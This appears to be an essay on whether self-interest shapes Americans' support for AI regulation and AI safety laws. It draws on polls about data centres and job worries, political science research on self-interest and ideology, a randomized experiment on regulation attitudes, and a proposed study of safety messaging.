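Self-interest is easier to see in opinions about data centres. In June, 44% of Americans opposed building new ones in the country, but 57% opposed one in their own community. In October the figures were 66% and 72%. (The June poll let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, so the two polls don't show how much opposition grew.)

In October, 78% of people in rural areas opposed a local data centre, compared with 69% of people in cities, who are much less likely to get one. Rural Americans lean Republican, and Republicans were less opposed than Democrats, so living near a possible site may increase opposition by more than nine points.

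Most of these people are probably worried about noise or electricity bills rather than AI safety. In the June poll, 77% were concerned that AI could make electricity more expensive, many more than feared for a job in their household. But even this concern may be weak, since only 4% of the same people chose electricity when Ipsos asked which everyday expense Congress should tackle first.

People can also care a great deal about AI safety and see nothing they can do about it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In the poll that the article describes, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was very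 or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Someone in Theusch's position could want a law and still do nothing else.

### How much self-interest shapes political opinions

Political scientists have debated for decades whether self-interest shapes people's opinions, mostly on taxes, welfare and health care. In a 1990 review, David Sears and Carolyn Funk found that measures of self-interest had a statistically significant effect on opinions (one unlikely to be due to chance) only about a quarter of the time, and even then the effect was usually small. The main exceptions were issues that affected people clearly and directly, especially taxes, according to Wikisum's *The limited effect of economic self-interest on the political attitudes of the mass public*, a set of student notes on the review.

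*Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) later found a similar result in American election surveys from 1972 to 2004. Symbolic attitudes, which are lasting loyalties and values such as ideology, predicted people's opinions on national health insurance and on guaranteed jobs and incomes much better than their own circumstances did.

The effect of self-interest on opinion also depends on timing. *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* (2010) describes an experiment with an invented proposal to raise tuition fees. People's financial interest predicted their opinion more strongly when the increase was near, while their views about equality predicted it more strongly when the increase was far off. By analogy, a worker who expects to lose a job next spring should be more likely to follow self-interest than one who fears an AI catastrophe in 2045.

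However, the older finding is weaker evidence about that catastrophe than it seems, because Sears and Funk counted only an issue's short-to-medium-term effect on a person's own material well-being as self-interest. Their definition covers losing a job next spring but not being killed in 2045, even though the person would lose far more by dying.

Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, argue that other researchers made self-interest look weak partly by using narrow definitions of this kind. Their wider definition includes losses a person expects later and interests that aren't about money, so it would cover a 25-year-old's fear of dying in an AI catastrophe.

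ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest* also says the older claims fail even on the narrow definition of self-interest. In a large American dataset it cites, over half of unemployed people wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with about a quarter of full-time workers.

The economist Bryan Caplan isn't persuaded by raw comparisons like this one. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, he asks for the same analysis with ideology held constant. He says he would count the result as evidence against him if the effect of self-interest shrank by less than 25% and the effect of ideology was small. If the 25-point gap between unemployed people and full-time workers fell to 15 points among people with the same ideology, that 40% drop would be too large to count as evidence against him.

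Caplan is right to control for ideology if unemployed people were already more left-wing before they lost their jobs. But if losing a job moved them to the left, controlling for ideology hides part of the effect he is trying to measure. Weeden and Kurzban think a person's circumstances are more likely than ideology to be a cause of their opinions.

Both sides' views are compatible with self-interest having little effect on how much people care about AI catastrophe. In Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine's *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think*, Kurzban accepts that self-interest may not matter "in domains distant from everyday concerns". Superintelligence, unlike jobs and electricity bills, isn't an everyday concern for most people.

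### Why the CBS pattern proves little

In the September CBS poll, people who wanted the government to restrict AI were especially likely to worry that it would take jobs. This doesn't show that they wanted restrictions to protect their own wages, because the worry was about jobs in general. A retired teacher, for example, can worry about her former pupils' jobs. Someone who already dislikes AI may also adopt the argument about jobs later because it supports their view.

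A third possibility is that something else causes both opinions. Suppose half of 1,000 people distrust technology companies. Among those 500, 80% expect job losses and 80% want restrictions. Among the other 500, 40% expect job losses and 40% want restrictions. Within each half, expecting job losses has no effect at all on wanting restrictions. The totals still look like this:

| | Number of people | Want restrictions |
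|---|---|---|
| Expect job losses | 600 | 400 (67%) |
| Don't expect job losses | 400 | 200 (50%) |

In this invented example, the 17-point gap comes entirely from distrust. A real poll could produce the same pattern, and surveying more people wouldn't remove it.

### Experiments

An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who receives which information. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave some people news about how technology would affect routine, repetitive jobs and others news about how it would affect white-collar jobs that involve mental work. A comparison group read neither. If people care about workers in general, either story should increase support for regulation. If they also care about themselves, the story about their own type of job should increase it more.

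On average, the stories had a modest effect. People who knew more about technology responded strongly to the AI stories, in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted. One explanation is that people have to understand a threat before they act on it, which would fit the older finding that self-interest matters most when the stake is clear. But knowledge of technology was not randomly assigned, so differences in education, income or occupation could also explain the stronger response.

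The experiment also offers some evidence on whether a personal message about AI persuades people better than one about society, but only for jobs. It can't show whether "AI might kill you" would win more support for safety laws than "AI might kill millions of people". Research on other issues suggests the answer may vary from person to person. According to Wikisum's *Chong, Citrin, and Conley*, a 2001 study found that people with a clear stake in an issue followed their own interests, while those without one were more open to arguments about what is good for society. So a message about wages might persuade a translator but have little effect on a pensioner.

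A direct test would randomly give each person a message about their own death, other people's deaths, or an unrelated subject, then ask whether they support an AI safety law. If about half of people do, reliably detecting a 5-point difference in support between two messages takes roughly 1,600 people per message. Researchers could then offer everyone $10 and let them give some of it to AI safety. Supporting a law in a survey is free, so only the donations would show whether a message had made anyone willing to pay.
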